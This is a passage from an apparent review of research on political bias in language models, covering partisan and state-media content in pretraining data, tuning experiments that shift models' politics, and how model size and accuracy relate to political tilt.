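A more basic difficulty is that the datasets are so similar. The stances of RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997, so Falcon2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, must mathematically have a correlation of at least about 0.84 with the Pile, which it was not trained on. A high correlation therefore shows only that a model resembles a pattern common to all four pretraining datasets, and perhaps to English web text in general, not that it took its positions from its own dataset in particular.

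The training data must matter somehow, because a base model has almost nothing else to learn political positions from. But the correlation doesn't show that the openly political documents are responsible, or how far a model's positions would shift if a developer doubled the number of right-leaning documents. The study also covers only text and questions in English, and its categories of left and right would not fit every country.

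### State media in training data

Training data can also favour a government. State media articles are easy to collect because they are usually plentiful and free. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a family of public pretraining datasets, for pages from state media websites. They counted independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as state media, along with outlets under government control. State media supplied 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl (a periodic download of much of the web), but 7.8% of the Belarusian pages and 17.8% of the Uyghur ones.

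Among English pages from state media, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest increase to independent publishers blocking crawlers while most controlled outlets did not. The figures depend on the classification of outlets such as Voice of America, which the 2025 ratings count as controlled but earlier ones do not. With the 2022 ratings, the share rises from 33% to 82%. With either set of ratings, a developer who switched to a newer crawl would get a different political mixture without choosing one.

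Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, studied whether such text affects a model's answers. They first looked for Chinese state-coordinated news in CulturaX, a public training dataset, by comparing sequences of five words. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, roughly 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Up to 24% of the documents that mention political leaders or institutions matched.

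Li and colleagues found a much lower share of state media, 0.2%, in FineWeb's Chinese text. The datasets differ, but the search method probably matters too. A search by web address misses state-written articles that other sites have copied, whereas a search by wording can find them.

Waight and colleagues then gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed them correctly 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed phrases from ordinary Chinese web pages. This suggests that the companies had not removed the material from their training data.

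The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on state-coordinated articles. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. In an example from the researchers' Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, both models were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, and the retrained model answered that China was a democracy.

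Unlike the study of left and right, this experiment deliberately changed the training data and then found a change in the model's answers. The size of the effect is less certain. As the researchers point out, documents used last in training tend to influence a model more, so the same articles scattered through ordinary pretraining might have had a weaker effect.

The behaviour of commercial models is consistent with the experiment. Nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and found the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of cases. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries with one dominant language. In countries where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when answering in that country's language. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-5.5.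 Companies may tune their models differently in different languages, so these comparisons are weaker evidence about training data than the experiment.

The researchers have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in this way. Domestic censorship can have this effect unintentionally, because it keeps critical articles from being published and therefore out of training datasets. The pattern is also hard to attribute to American developers' politics, since few of them would want their models to praise the Chinese government.

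### Why outsiders can't check closed models

A researcher would need random samples of a closed model's training data from every stage to repeat the study by Ceron and colleagues on it. The companies that make the leading commercial models do not release these samples. Their post-training data would be especially useful, because Olmo's lean was strongest there.

Outsiders can use public datasets as substitutes for a model's training data, but the results are hard to interpret. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) examined which news sources several models preferred. The models' training data was not public, so the researchers searched a range of public datasets for documents containing both a source's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the models' preferences. The substitutes may have differed too much from the real data, or simple counts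 may be a poor guide to what a model learns, but nobody can tell which without the real data.

Testing what a model has memorised, as Waight and colleagues did, can indicate that certain text was in the training data, but not how much of the data was political or what a company removed.

A company could easily run the check on its own data. Ceron and colleagues needed about a day on a single graphics chip to classify 100,000 documents, so a sample as large as the one from Dolma 3 would take roughly five days. The company could then publish the counts without releasing the documents. The check takes so little time and hardware that competition for staff and computing power would be a weak excuse for skipping it.

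## Experiments that change a model's politics through tuning

Waight and colleagues changed a model's politics by training it further on Chinese state media. Other teams have done the same by training on surprisingly small amounts of left-leaning or right-leaning text. In the most thorough of these experiments, the model's politics shifted considerably while its mathematics score barely changed.

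### Early experiments with partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news, and three from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums. The researchers then gave the models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that produces an economic and a social score, each from −10 (left or liberal) to +10 (right or conservative).

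The models mostly moved towards the politics of the text they were further trained on. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from +2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved that score by 1.60 points and news by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or for longer, did not push RoBERTa to the ends of the scale.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's politics affected its performance on practical tasks. They trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same examples to detect hate speech and misinformation. On hate speech, overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On misinformation, the original scored 88.8%, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6%, and the version trained on right-leaning news 86.5%. Ability therefore changed along with politics in this case,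 but a technical trade-off would require a partisan version to gain accuracy from its tilt, and none gained any real amount.

The overall scores did not show differences between groups. Versions trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate speech against black people and Muslims, and stricter about misinformation from right-leaning media. Versions trained on right-leaning text were stricter about misinformation from outlets such as CNN and the New York Times. However, the hate speech results did not always follow political leaning. Of the four partisan versions, the one trained on right-leaning news was best at detecting hate speech against men, and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was worst.

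Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, tested 24 conversational assistants, including GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok, rather than older models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are not chatbots. Each assistant took each of 11 political questionnaires ten times. Most came out left of centre on most of the questionnaires, with average Political Compass scores of −3.69 on economics and −4.19 on social questions. However, the Nolan Test classified most of the same models as moderates, so the result depends partly on the questionnaire.

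Rozado then tuned three copies of GPT-3.5 to chosen political positions. He trained LeftWingGPT on about 34,000 passages, some from magazines such as The Atlantic and some generated by GPT-3.5. He trained RightWingGPT on about 32,000, including some from National Review, and DepolarizingGPT on about 14,000 longer passages meant to combine both sides' views. These datasets are small compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, which has 2.3 million examples. Each copy moved roughly to its intended position. Rozado tested the copies only on politics, so the experiment can't show whether the tuning affected their ability.

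### Two hundred answers about economics

Rozado deliberately changed a model's politics using openly political writing. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether dry technical material could change a model's politics unintentionally. They collected 200 technical questions about economics, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue, and had another model, Claude Opus 4, answer each in three ways. The right-leaning answer to the tax question warns that taxes on capital and profits discourage investment. The left-leaning answer treats capital income and wealth as essential parts of a progressive tax system. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and administrative cost.

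All three sets are written in academic prose and mention no parties, politicians or culture-war topics. The researchers checked that every answer was factually defensible, and the sets passed OpenAI's moderation check for tuning data. The researchers then tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set.

Next, they asked the copies about subjects that the training answers never mentioned. A model judge scored each response from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the researchers calculated

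shift = average score of the tuned model − average score of the original model

They did this for each question, using five responses from each model, and then averaged the shifts within each topic. A negative shift is a move to the right. On criminal justice, for example, the original GPT-4.1 averaged about 0.65, and the copy tuned on right-leaning answers shifted by −0.32, to about 0.33.

The table gives the shifts for five of the ten topics. The last column is for an untuned copy with five of the right-leaning answers in its prompt.

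| Topic | Tuned on right-leaning answers | Tuned on balanced answers | Tuned on left-leaning answers | Shown five right-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 | −0.08 |
| Education | −0.21 | −0.06 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 | 0.00 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 | −0.03 |
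| Average of ten topics | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.01 |

Graham and colleagues call this spread "ideological generalisation". They suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write such answers about economics, then answers other questions as that person would. They haven't tested this explanation directly. The tuning caused almost no shift in answers to control questions about hobbies and jigsaw puzzles. But it did affect answers about literal directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose "right" or a similar option 47% of the time, the right-leaning copies about 54% and the left-leaning copies about 41%. Some of the effect may therefore be a shallow association between words.

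The balanced answers moved the model slightly to the right. Graham and colleagues conclude that balanced economics still has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The shift of −0.05 also took the model closer to the middle of the scale, since the original model averaged 0.58 across the ten topics.

Some responses were much more extreme than anything in the training answers. The left-leaning copy produced an argument that redistributing power usually requires violence or a credible threat of it. A copy tuned on a chattier version of the right-leaning answers produced a response attributing most of the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans to genes, a claim dismissed in the original model's output.

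The political slant of the tuning data explains only part of this. On 85 prompts designed to elicit far-right views, the average extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 whether the model was tuned on right-leaning or balanced answers. On a similar set of far-left prompts, the right-leaning copy scored 0.31, not far below the left-leaning copy's 0.37. Other researchers have found that almost any tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which may explain much of these results.

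### Tuning compared with examples in the prompt

A developer can also steer a model by putting examples in its prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Graham and colleagues compared this method with tuning by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of the training answers, presented as its own earlier responses, and telling it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. They repeated this with five random selections of answers.

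On new economics questions, the right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21, most of the −0.26 shift from tuning. On the other topics they had almost no effect, and on criminal justice the model moved slightly left. The left-leaning examples were far more effective, with an average shift of about +0.15 outside economics, roughly three-quarters of the effect of tuning. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, which may have made it easier to prompt in that direction.

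The comparison isn't quite equal, because one method used five examples and the other used 200, four times over. Prompting also works better on some models than others. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt telling a model to answer from the left or the right usually had little effect, but politically loaded examples in the user's message shifted the larger and newer models considerably.

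Graham and colleagues recommend previewing the effect of tuning by trying examples in a prompt, which takes fewer resources than tuning. For the right-leaning answers, this preview would have been falsely reassuring, because the average shift was −0.01 with prompting and −0.20 with tuning.

### How well the result holds up

GPT-4.1 scored responses from versions of itself, so the researchers repeated the scoring with three other model judges. The general pattern was the same with all three, but the size of the shifts varied. The average shifts were −0.14 for the right-leaning copy and +0.24 for the left-leaning one with one judge, and −0.21 and +0.15 with another. The experiment therefore can't show which set of answers had the stronger effect.

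The same pattern appeared in a test that used no judge. Given 159 choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the original model picked the left-leaning one 70% of the time, the right-leaning copy 42% and the left-leaning copy 86%. On the Political Compass, the right-leaning copy moved from −8.38 to −4.00 on economics, which is still left of centre. The balanced copy ended at −3.50, slightly further right than the copy trained to lean right.

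Tuning on right-leaning answers shifted Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google, by an average of −0.04, while tuning on left-leaning answers shifted it by +0.09. Graham and colleagues describe this as a weaker version of the same effect. Their description fits the left-leaning result, but balanced answers shifted Gemma by −0.06, more than the right-leaning ones did, so the right-leaning content may have added nothing on this measure. The multiple-choice test better supports their description, as Gemma chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before tuning, 32% after tuning on balanced answers and 21% after tuning on right-leaning ones.

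Other datasets produced similar results, including some that a business might use. Fifty answers in the style of a human resources consultant, advising on matters such as pronouns and working from home, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. Human-written text from think tanks shifted it by −0.07 or +0.11, depending on the think tanks' politics. GPT-4.1 even scored right of centre on both halves of the Political Compass after tuning on 100 answers favouring country music over genres such as hip-hop.

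### What a mathematics test would have missed

Graham and colleagues also gave their models GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level mathematics problems. The original GPT-4.1 answered 94.6% correctly, the right-leaning copy 94.1%, the left-leaning copy 94.5% and the balanced copy 94.8%. The right-leaning and left-leaning copies differed by 0.4 percentage points, so a buyer who compared them on this test might reasonably treat them as equivalent, although they were 0.52 apart on criminal justice on a scale from 0 to 1.

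A developer who relied on such a test would have released either copy without noticing the change, so a model could acquire a political tilt through neglect. The moderation check would not have helped, because the training data had already passed it.

GSM8K scores did show more serious damage in one model, which the researchers tuned on pseudoscientific food safety advice. Its score fell to 78.4%. Every other tuned model stayed within one point of the original.

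These scores are evidence against a technical trade-off between political tilt and mathematics, because the tilt moved a long way in either direction with almost no loss in score. But the evidence that ability was unchanged comes from one fairly easy benchmark, GSM8K. A model that already scores nearly 95% has little room to improve, and the benchmark doesn't test coding or factual knowledge. Factual questions matter most here because, in arguments like Hagendorff's, they are where the conflict with neutrality arises.

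### Whether the tilt begins before or after post-training

Tuning can change a model's politics, but commercial models may have had their usual lean before tuning. Rozado tested this by giving the same 11 questionnaires to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. They scored close to the centre, about where random answers would have put them, which suggests that the lean begins in post-training. But Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of Olmo 3 already leaned in the same direction as the versions from later stages of training.

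Both results could be correct, because base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they answer questionnaires very poorly. In Rozado's tests, 42% of the base models' responses contained no valid answer, compared with 11% for assistants. Many of the valid answers were doubtful too. A program matched each response to a permitted answer, and its choice agreed with Rozado's own reading only 56% of the time for base models, compared with 93% for assistants.

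Incoherent answers pull a model's score towards the centre. Suppose that a base model favours the left-wing option 70% of the time when it answers coherently, but does so on only 15% of occasions and otherwise picks one of two options at random. Then

share of left-wing answers = (0.15 × 70%) + (0.85 × 50%) = 53%

A model that gives left-leaning answers 53% of the time can be reported as centrist or as leaning slightly left, depending on how many answers are collected. A questionnaire with 62 statements, taken ten times, yields 620 answers and a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a researcher who used it would conclude that the model was close to the centre. Ceron and colleagues collected more than 500,000 answers from each model. With that many, 53% is clearly different from 50%, and a researcher would report a weak lean to the left.

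The example also shows why the lean could seem to arise in post-training. If a developer taught this model to answer every question coherently, using data with no political content, its share of left-wing answers would rise from 53% to 70%. Rozado says the questionnaires can neither confirm nor rule out this possibility.

The details of the study by Ceron and colleagues fit this explanation. The base models' positions were weak. Olmo's were indistinguishable from no position on two of the eight policy issues, and Pythia's on four.

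A political lean can also be measured without making the model choose an answer. Rozado's later study, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), counted how often models used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, and used a model judge to label the politics of their policy recommendations and their attitudes to 290 public figures. On all three measures, base models leaned mildly left and assistants further left. On questionnaires, base models again scored near the centre. The lean therefore probably starts in pretraining, but it's hard to say how much post-training adds, because incoherent text makes a base model's lean look smaller than it is.

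The strongest evidence that post-training changes a model's politics concerns countries rather than parties. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models. They presented each model with disputes between two countries, for example over a military aircraft that one had shot down, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed no significant preference for or against China. The tuned version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1.

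Incoherence doesn't easily explain that result, because Bladon and Bent read the probabilities that each model assigned to the two permitted answers, and Qwen's base version put 99.8% of its probability on them. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country, although seven families are too few to rule out chance. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have preferences that such questions don't reveal. A preference for a country may also have a different cause than a lean to the left.

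### Experiments that separate the stages

Olmo's developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each stage of training, so outsiders can see when a preference appears. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) used them to trace a non-political preference, a bias towards harmless options. The bias appeared in Olmo's chat model during preference tuning, but never in the reasoning model, which went through the same stages. The chat model had learned from comparisons of chat answers, and the reasoning model from comparisons of good and bad reasoning, so the content of the data seems to have mattered more than the stage.

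Studies disagree about which part of post-training is responsible for a model's politics. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models under controlled conditions, found that supervised fine-tuning generally sets a model's values and that later preference tuning rarely changes them. When preference tuning did change them, the effect depended on the method, even with identical data.

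Another way to separate the stages is to swap the tuning data of two base models. If a bias stays with the base model after the swap, pretraining is its likely source. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) applied this method to cognitive biases (systematic errors of reasoning) and found that they depended more on the base model than on the tuning data. The same test would also work for political tilt, but errors of reasoning and political positions may not have the same source.

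Post-training may also hide a model's political lean without removing it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that this happened in Llama 3.1. When the researchers strengthened a pattern inside the model that was associated with partisanship, its text became more partisan, though sometimes it favoured the opposite side to the one they expected. A model that sounds neutral after tuning might therefore be easy to make partisan again.

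On balance, the evidence suggests that pretraining gives most models a weak lean to the left, and that post-training determines how consistently they express it. The tuning experiments also show that a few hundred examples can strengthen or weaken this lean or, with some datasets, reverse it.

### From small experiments to commercial training

Small experiments by Graham and colleagues showed that training data about one subject can change a model's politics on others. This matters most for businesses that buy a finished model and tune it with a few hundred examples of their own, because the researchers did almost exactly that.

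The result is harder to apply to the companies that build the leading models, because their training sets are much larger and more varied, and variety weakens the effect. When Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 everyday questions, the shift to the left fell by about half, to +0.10, and the shift to the right almost disappeared, at −0.02. So 200 slanted answers among Olmo's 2.3 million might have no measurable effect. But mixing would not dilute a lean that runs through much of the training set, as seems to be the case for the political documents in Olmo's.

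Graham and colleagues also started with a finished assistant, GPT-4.1, so the economics answers had the extra influence of text used last in training. They used only supervised fine-tuning and only models that don't reason at length before answering. Leading developers now rely heavily on further training that rewards correct answers, and politics may not spread through a model in the same way during that training.

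A small experiment also can't show what a company intended, and Rozado warns against treating the results as proof that developers deliberately gave their models political views. The lean could come from the instructions given to human raters, or from the culture those raters share. It could also pass from one company's model to another's, because developers often train on answers that other models wrote, as Olmo's developers did with DeepSeek R1. Rozado doubts that training on ChatGPT's answers could explain the lean in all 24 assistants.

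Only a model's developer can find out which of these happened, by training the model with and without the suspected data. Detecting a shift is much easier. Graham and colleagues used about 400 questions on ten topics, and a company that asked its model those questions before and after each round of tuning would have noticed the changes that did not show up in GSM8K scores.

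## Whether larger and more accurate models are more or less neutral

Graham and colleagues changed a model's politics and found little effect on its mathematics score. Other researchers have asked whether, conversely, a model's politics change as it becomes more truthful, larger or more accurate. If every gain in ability strengthened a model's political tilt, developers competing on ability would make their models less neutral even without working on political content.

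### Training models to prefer true statements

Hagendorff's argument that aligned models must lean left depends partly on a link between truthfulness and politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for that link in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used reward models, which score text instead of writing it, so researchers can compare a model's scores for two statements.

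The training data came from four sets of true and false statements. One contains facts from Wikipedia, one covers science, and one consists of questions chosen because language models tend to answer them falsely. GPT-4 and Gemini wrote the fourth, which has 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods. The researchers used three sizes of Pythia, with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size on each set, 12 combinations in all, to score true statements above false ones.

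Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the difference was usually greater in the larger models.

The lean varied by topic. Adding up the coefficients in the researchers' statistical analysis gives the average score of right-leaning statements minus that of left-leaning ones:

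| Topic | Right minus left |
|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The models' left lean was over three times as large on labour unions as on climate change, even though evidence favours one side much more clearly on climate change. One would expect the reverse if the lean came from factual accuracy. On taxation, the models slightly preferred the right-leaning statements.

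Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the political lean. The first was that the supposedly neutral training data might have contained political content, so they searched it for political keywords and read the matches. About 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others was political, including 35 science questions about climate change. They removed these examples before training, and the lean still appeared.

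The lean might also have come from wording. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements containing "not", and so to right-leaning statements as well. To check, the researchers trained a simple model that uses only sequences of up to three words. On the 4,000 generated facts, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so wording may explain that result. On the other three sets, its scores had no clear relation to those of the Pythia models.

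The source of the lean is therefore still unknown. Pythia's pretraining data is an obvious candidate, since Ceron and colleagues found that it leans left. GPT-3.5 may also have written more persuasive statements for the left.

The experiment can't show that training for truth caused the left lean, because it didn't include the same Pythia models trained towards an unrelated goal, such as preferring short answers. If those models also leaned left, training for truth would not be the cause. Three existing reward models, which other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left, which hints at this possibility. Fulay and colleagues say it remains open whether training for truth produces more or less bias than training for other goals.

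### Larger models and German parties

In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes without giving them any special training. They used the Wahl-O-Mat, a public tool that compares a German voter's views with those of the parties. Its 2025 edition has 38 statements, including one that the minimum wage should rise to €15 by 2026. Seven open models answered "yes", "neutral" or "no" to each statement, in German and in English.

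A model's agreement with a party is an average over the statements. The same answer counts as 1, opposite answers count as 0, and a neutral answer counts as half when the party takes a firm position. The researchers then imagined a parliament in which each party's seats are proportional to its agreement with the model, and gave the parties positions from −1 to +1 in the order in which they sit. In English, Llama 3 70B (70 billion parameters) agreed 79% with Die Linke, 70% with the SPD, 70% with the Greens, 38% with the CDU/CSU and 25% with the AfD:

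lean = [(−1 × 79) + (−0.5 × 70) + (0 × 70) + (0.5 × 38) + (1 × 25)] ÷ 282 = −0.25

Exler and colleagues report this as a lean of 25% to the left. On average, the lean was 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for those with 70 billion. The published agreement scores also give a figure for each model, averaged over the two languages:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Lean to the left |
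|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 | 13% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32 | 13% |
| Simplescaling S1 | 32 | 15% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 24% |

Seven models in three size groups is a small sample for a general rule, and Mistral accounts for much of the difference between the small and medium groups. It answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements. Because a neutral answer earns half a point with any party that has a firm position, a model that nearly always answers "neutral" scores close to the centre whatever its leaning. Without Mistral, the small models average 12%, barely below the medium ones.

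The better evidence comes from comparing models within each generation of Llama. The lean rose from 11% to 19% in Llama 2 and from 13% to 24% in Llama 3. These are only two comparisons, both between models from Meta, but a difference between companies can't explain the increases.

### Central scores in small models

Mistral's neutral answers pull a questionnaire score towards the centre, as do the incoherent answers of base models. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The models answered the 62 statements of the Political Compass in 14 languages, under 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details.

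Besides each model's position, the researchers calculated how often its most probable answer to an economic statement moved it to the left. A model whose answers did not depend on the statements' content would score 0.50.

| Family | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 3 (4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters) | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

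The social statements gave almost the same pattern. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre of the compass, but its answers showed no political direction, and random answers would have produced the same score. The rise with size therefore partly reflects greater ability, because a model has to understand a statement before it can answer with consistent politics. A developer who chose the smallest model for its central score would get a less capable model that is not really neutral.

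Larger models were also better at arguing for whichever side the researchers assigned. Gemma 3 12B normally scored −2.73 on the economic scale, but scored +6.94 when told to answer as a supporter of free markets and −7.42 when told to answer as a Marxist. That flexibility should help a model write equally good essays for opposing sides.

Asking for moderation was less effective and mostly made the same opinions milder. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%, but 64% of its answers still leaned left, compared with 71% before.

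Other studies disagree about the effect of size. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that larger models moved towards the libertarian left in 14 languages. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found weaker bias in the larger ones.

The effect of size can change direction with the task, so larger models do not always lean further left. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) had models summarise equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles. The smallest Gemma 3 model wrote fairly balanced summaries, while larger ones moved to the right. Smaller Qwen 2.5 models leaned left, but the largest moved towards the centre-right.

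### Economic questions with published answers

Whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced employment is a factual question, and economists publish estimates of these effects. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) used such estimates in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* to test whether models get the facts wrong more often in one political direction.

They started with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each one, a model was given a description of the setting, a cause and an outcome, and had to classify the effect on the outcome as an increase, a decrease, not significant or mixed. The published finding served as the correct answer.

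To identify politically contested questions, the researchers asked four language models, without access to the published results, what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. The models' majority verdicts on what each side would expect differed for 1,056 questions. The published finding matched one side's expectation in 878 of these, the interventionist side's in 507 and the free-market side's in 371.

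The researchers tested 20 models on these 878 questions. On average, the models answered 70.3% correctly when the evidence fitted interventionist expectations and 59.8% when it fitted free-market ones:

accuracy gap = 70.3% − 59.8% = +10.5 percentage points

The gap was positive for 17 of the 20 models. It was largest in healthcare (20.2 points) and in welfare and redistribution (14.7), and almost absent in trade (1.0). Rewording the instructions or showing the models a solved example made little difference.

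A second measure covers the direction of the mistakes:

error lean = 100 × (interventionist errors − free-market errors) ÷ all errors

An interventionist error is a wrong answer that matches what an interventionist would expect. Qwen 3-8B got 124 of the 507 interventionist questions and 166 of the 371 free-market questions wrong, a total of 290 errors. Its error lean was +16.9, so interventionist errors outnumbered free-market errors by about 49. Some wrong answers, such as "mixed", may fit neither side.

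A model that is equally accurate on questions with interventionist and free-market answers would tend to score below zero on this measure, because the test has more interventionist answers and so offers more chances to make a free-market error. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, and always picks the opposing side's answer when it is wrong, would make about 203 free-market errors and 148 interventionist ones, for an error lean of about −16. The averages of +2.3 for closed models and +7.3 for open ones therefore probably understate the lean.

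Lee and colleagues partly corrected for this by comparing 352 questions from each side, matched for subject and difficulty. The number of models with a positive error lean rose from 15 to 18, and the accuracy gap fell only slightly, to 9.5 points.

Closed models had a smaller accuracy gap than open ones, at 8.5 points against 14.2. Three closed models were slightly more accurate on the free-market questions: Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4. Gemini was the most accurate model overall, with about 83% on both sides.

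### How far to trust the economic labels

Language models from some of the same families as the models under test classified what each political side would expect. Two economics professors checked 126 of the classifications; one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%. But they judged whether existing classifications were valid instead of labelling the questions themselves, which makes agreement more likely. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated the difficulty of the questions for the matched comparison.

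The published findings may also not represent economic effects in general, because journals may be more likely to publish papers on certain questions or with certain results.

A gap in accuracy can also arise without political preference. The interventionist answer was correct for 57.7% of the 878 questions. When the models' answers matched one side, they were interventionist 59.5% of the time, which is close to the true share. A model that guessed the more common kind of answer when unsure would do better on questions where the interventionist answer is correct, even with no political leaning. The matched comparison doesn't rule this out, because a model could have learned from the economics literature which kind of answer is more common.

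Whatever the cause, if labour questions follow the average pattern, a user who asks about a minimum wage rise that reduced employment is more likely to get a wrong answer than one who asks about a rise that didn't. The user will probably take the answer as a summary of research, not as an opinion.

### Why the studies clash

In the experiments by Fulay and Exler, tilt mostly grew with size. In the economic test, the models with the least tilt were among the most accurate. Part of the explanation may be that the researchers tested different ranges of ability. The economic study's published results allow a rough check, using accuracy on the uncontested questions as the measure of ability:

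| Accuracy on uncontested questions | Models | Average accuracy gap on contested questions |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 3 | +10.0 points |
| 60% to 70% | 3 | +15.7 points |
| 70% to 75% | 7 | +14.0 points |
| Above 75% | 7 | +4.8 points |

The gap is largest in mid-range models, smaller in the weakest, and smallest in the strongest. This may be because weak models make many of their mistakes at random, while mid-range models have learned what people usually say about a policy and rely on that when they can't work out the particular case. The strongest models more often know or can infer the finding, so they rely less on general expectations.

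The effect of tuning fits the first half of this account. The tuned version of Qwen 3-8B answered 57.5% of contested questions correctly, compared with 46.3% for the base version, but its accuracy gap rose from 9.9 to 20.3 points.

The model families also fit it fairly well. Among the Llama models, the gap was between 9 and 12 points for the three smallest and 17.3 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Among the more accurate Qwen models, it fell from 20.3 points to 15.0 as size increased from 8 to 32 billion parameters. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, though, since the Llama model with 1 billion parameters did better on uncontested questions than the one with 8 billion.

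Twenty models are too few to establish such a curve. Grok 3-mini doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored 76.7% on uncontested questions and still had a gap of 16.6 points. The strongest models may also have memorised more of the published papers, in which case their smaller gap might not carry over to new research. And companies may have tuned the strongest models to reduce political tilt.

The studies also measured different things. Exler and colleagues recorded opinions, whereas Lee and colleagues recorded factual mistakes, and a model can improve on facts without changing its opinions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was slightly more accurate on free-market findings but came out left of centre on a Swiss political questionnaire in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026).

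Competition on factual ability should reduce the accuracy gap, since a model that answered every economic question correctly would have a gap of zero. But it could leave a tilt on questions of value unchanged. One such question in Barmettler's test was whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

A chatbot's accuracy also depends on its sources. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers built two fact-checking chatbots, one limited to left-leaning websites and the other to right-leaning ones. The left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning bot 80% to 86%. The two were closer on false headlines. The difference depends on which websites the researchers chose, and the study doesn't show how a bot with access to both kinds would perform.

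### Newer models and missing evidence

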